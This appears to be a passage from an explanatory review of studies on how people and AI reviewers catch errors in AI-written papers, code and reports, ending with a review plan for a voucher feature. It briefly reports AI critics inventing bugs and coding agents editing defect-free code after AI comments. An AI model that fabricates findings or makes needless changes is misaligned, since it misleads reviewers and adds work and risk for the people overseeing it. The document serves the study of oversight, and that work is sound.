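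Tufano and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, showing the AI review only after the person has finished. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence as a Second Reader* (Robert, Sathyamurthy and colleagues, 2025) used that order for chest X-rays. Fifteen doctors read 300 X-rays without AI and immediately reread each one with it. Their sensitivity rose from 72.8% to 83.5%, while specificity barely changed (71.1% to 72.0%). By my calculation, discriminability (d′) rose from about 1.2 to 1.6, so the doctors weren't just reporting findings more readily.

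The trial had no group that took a second look without AI, so some of the gain could have come from rereading. It also didn't compare showing the AI result first with showing it last. Kunar's laboratory result, that people miss fewer targets when they search before seeing the computer's marks, is more direct evidence about order. Because the person has to do a full review first, this approach can't save the time that many organisations want AI review to save.

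### What AI reviewers catch

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested 11 AI setups on them, including two commercial review tools. The best setup caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all 11 together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (recording the planned analysis in advance) and about whether the researchers had reported all their measures. No system flagged their absence. If the 11 systems' misses had been independent, the catch rates in this test imply that together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors. Adding more AI reviewers therefore doesn't solve the problem if they all miss the same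 omissions.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Some comments that didn't match a planted error were probably correct, because the original papers had flaws of their own. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and all 11 together made 3,641, including duplicates. At one minute per comment, checking the combined set would take about six hours per paper. The best system cost about 30 cents per paper, so nearly all the expense would be human time.

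Another benchmark did measure false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) planted 65 defects in AI-written scientific code, and automatic checks combined with an AI reviewer stopped 64 of them. Depending on the model, the AI reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached it, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The model that caught 46 defects also made the most false rejections, and it rejected two of the 46 for reasons other than the planted defect.

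A reviewer like this is useful if another AI system handles the rejections, but it could overwhelm a person. If 50 of 1,000 changes were faulty, the AI reviewer would, at these rates, reject about 49 of them and 551 of the 950 sound ones, so only 8% of its rejections would be justified. A person checking the rejections would rarely find a real problem and might start to dismiss them.

How many errors an AI reviewer finds also depends on its instructions. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in computer science papers, and two older open-weight models caught 12.1% of them. Adding an instruction to cross-check the claims raised this to 22.2%. Stronger models would probably do better, but it is still worth asking an AI reviewer to verify specific claims, not just to give its opinion of the paper.

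AI reviewers can also check material that people tend to skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for opening the authors' code, which one said a human reviewer wouldn't have done. But another scientist accepted an AI finding as probably correct without reading all the code, and some used a second AI tool to check a finding. So an expert's agreement with an AI reviewer may not be an independent check.

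### People working with AI critics

A person can filter out some of an AI reviewer's false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which McAleese and colleagues trained AI models to criticise AI-written code. These critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented some. People working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone. But according to Jain and colleagues, the combined teams did not perform better overall than the critic alone.

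Jain and colleagues looked for a better way to combine people and AI. Their AI fact-checker was more accurate than the people overall, judging 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was correct only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Using the human answers for those 280 sentences and the AI answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

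The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI fact-checker's output for these difficult sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised the accuracy of individual ratings from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was correct, and people did no worse with it when the verdict was wrong. Showing the AI's verdict and reasoning helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. When more people rated the difficult sentences using only the evidence, their majority vote brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

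This is some of the best evidence about how to help people check AI output, but it has two limits. First, the benefit of showing raters evidence disappeared in a later round, after they had become more practised, and showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. Second, directing people to uncertain cases uses their time well, but nobody checked the sentences on which the AI was confident. Based on the published percentages, those sentences contained about 125 of the roughly 167 remaining errors.

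Workplace trials provide less evidence about how many errors reviewers find. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared showing developers at a Swedish company an AI review at the start with giving them AI help on request. The developers generally preferred to see the AI review at the start, but the trial didn't measure how many errors they found. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) compared 94 programmers who saw an AI-generated score for their changes with 99 who didn't. The programmers had chosen whether to use the new interface, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

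AI comments can also cause unnecessary changes to correct code. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), two AI coding agents received reviews from GitHub Copilot on five pull requests that had no defects. Each agent edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. Every such edit could introduce an error, and someone has to review it.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Planting errors can show how much a review process misses. Suppose that a team plants 20 errors in its work, and reviewers find 14 of them along with 7 real errors. They have found 70% of the planted errors. If real errors are equally hard to find, then

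total real errors = 7 / 0.70 = 10

and about three remain.

This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 planted errors. A reviewer who finds 14 of the 20 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 48% to 85%, which would leave between one and eight real errors undetected. The range is wider still because the number of real errors the reviewer found also depends partly on chance.

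The assumption that real and planted errors are equally hard to find matters even more. If reviewers find real errors only half as often as planted ones, the seven they found are from an estimated total of 20, and 13 remain. Errors in AI output may well be harder to find than planted ones, so teams would ideally plant mistakes that an AI system made and an earlier reviewer missed.

Litvak suggests estimating the number of each kind of error separately. If reviewers find 80% of planted calculation errors but only 10% of planted omissions, each omission they find implies about ten in total. But this fails when they find none, as happened with the seven omissions, because zero can't be scaled up.

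Airports plant fake threats in everyday work, using threat image projection software that inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags. A message then shows the screener whether they caught the threat. This gives the airport a record of each screener's performance and gives screeners feedback they would rarely get from real threats.

Planting errors may also change how people search. Peltier and Becker summarise seven experiments by Wolfe and colleagues on searches for rare targets. Only mixing in periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find more. False alarms also rose, and people got no better at telling targets from non-targets, so they had mainly become more willing to report a target. That may be worthwhile when missing an error would be very harmful. A software team that planted errors would need to keep a list of them and make sure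 that none could reach customers.

### A plan for a twelve-file change

As an invented example, an AI system adds gift vouchers to an online shop by changing 12 files and about 900 lines. The request says that vouchers must expire after a year. The change contains three errors:

- Nothing checks the expiry date.
- One file checks that a voucher is unused, but another marks it as used only after payment, so a customer with two browser windows open can spend it twice.
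- The code accepts a voucher with a negative value.

The plan below combines the more promising remedies. Nobody seems to have tested the whole combination.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Run the automatic tests and checks | Tested on AI output, together with an AI reviewer |
| 2. List what the request requires before opening the code | Untested |
| 3. Put files that depend on each other together | Untested for finding errors |
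| 4. Read all 12 files without seeing AI comments | Tested elsewhere, on images |
| 5. Read again for security problems | Tested elsewhere, on a short program |
| 6. Read the AI comments, with evidence but no overall verdict | Tested on AI output, for facts but not code |
| 7. Have another person read the voucher and payment files alone | Tested on AI output, for facts but not code |
| 8. Check for files that nobody has opened | Untested |

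Step 2 should catch the missing expiry check, because the reviewer writes "expires after a year" and then has to find the line that enforces it. This is more dependable than hoping to notice that the check is missing, which AI reviewers may also fail to do.

Step 3 makes the reviewer more likely to find the double-spending error because it puts the code that checks the voucher together with the code that marks it as used. In alphabetical order, files for emails and invoices might come between them. The reviewer can then more easily ask what happens if someone pays after the check but before the voucher is marked as used.

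A general warning about security may not be enough to help reviewers find the negative value, since such a warning helped few reviewers find a similar error in the holiday program. In step 5, the reviewer should therefore try zero, negative and very large values wherever a customer can enter a number.

In step 6, the AI reviewer should point to a specific line and give an example of it going wrong, because a person can check this more quickly than a general criticism. The AI reviewer could also write a failing test, but *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports that the most common fault in AI-generated tests is a wrong expected result, so a person still has to check that the expected result is correct.

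This plan would probably take two people several hours. That makes sense for code that handles money or personal data, but for a change to the wording of a help page, the automatic checks and one careful reading should be enough. The team could also estimate what the process misses by planting 20 errors across a few months of changes, since a single change is too small to give a useful estimate.

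### Proofs and reports

If an AI-written proof has a formal version, people need to check only the formal statement and definitions. If it doesn't, the first reader should note every step they can't justify, and do this before seeing any AI comments. The second reader could look for counterexamples to the general claims. These trials didn't test that division of work on AI-written proofs.

For a report, a program should first check that the references exist. The reviewer can then list what a complete report would cover and compare important claims with their sources. The participants in the study by Jain and colleagues checked facts in AI-written text, so the results apply more directly to reports than to code or proofs. The results support showing the reviewer the relevant passages without an AI verdict, at least if the reviewer is new to the task.
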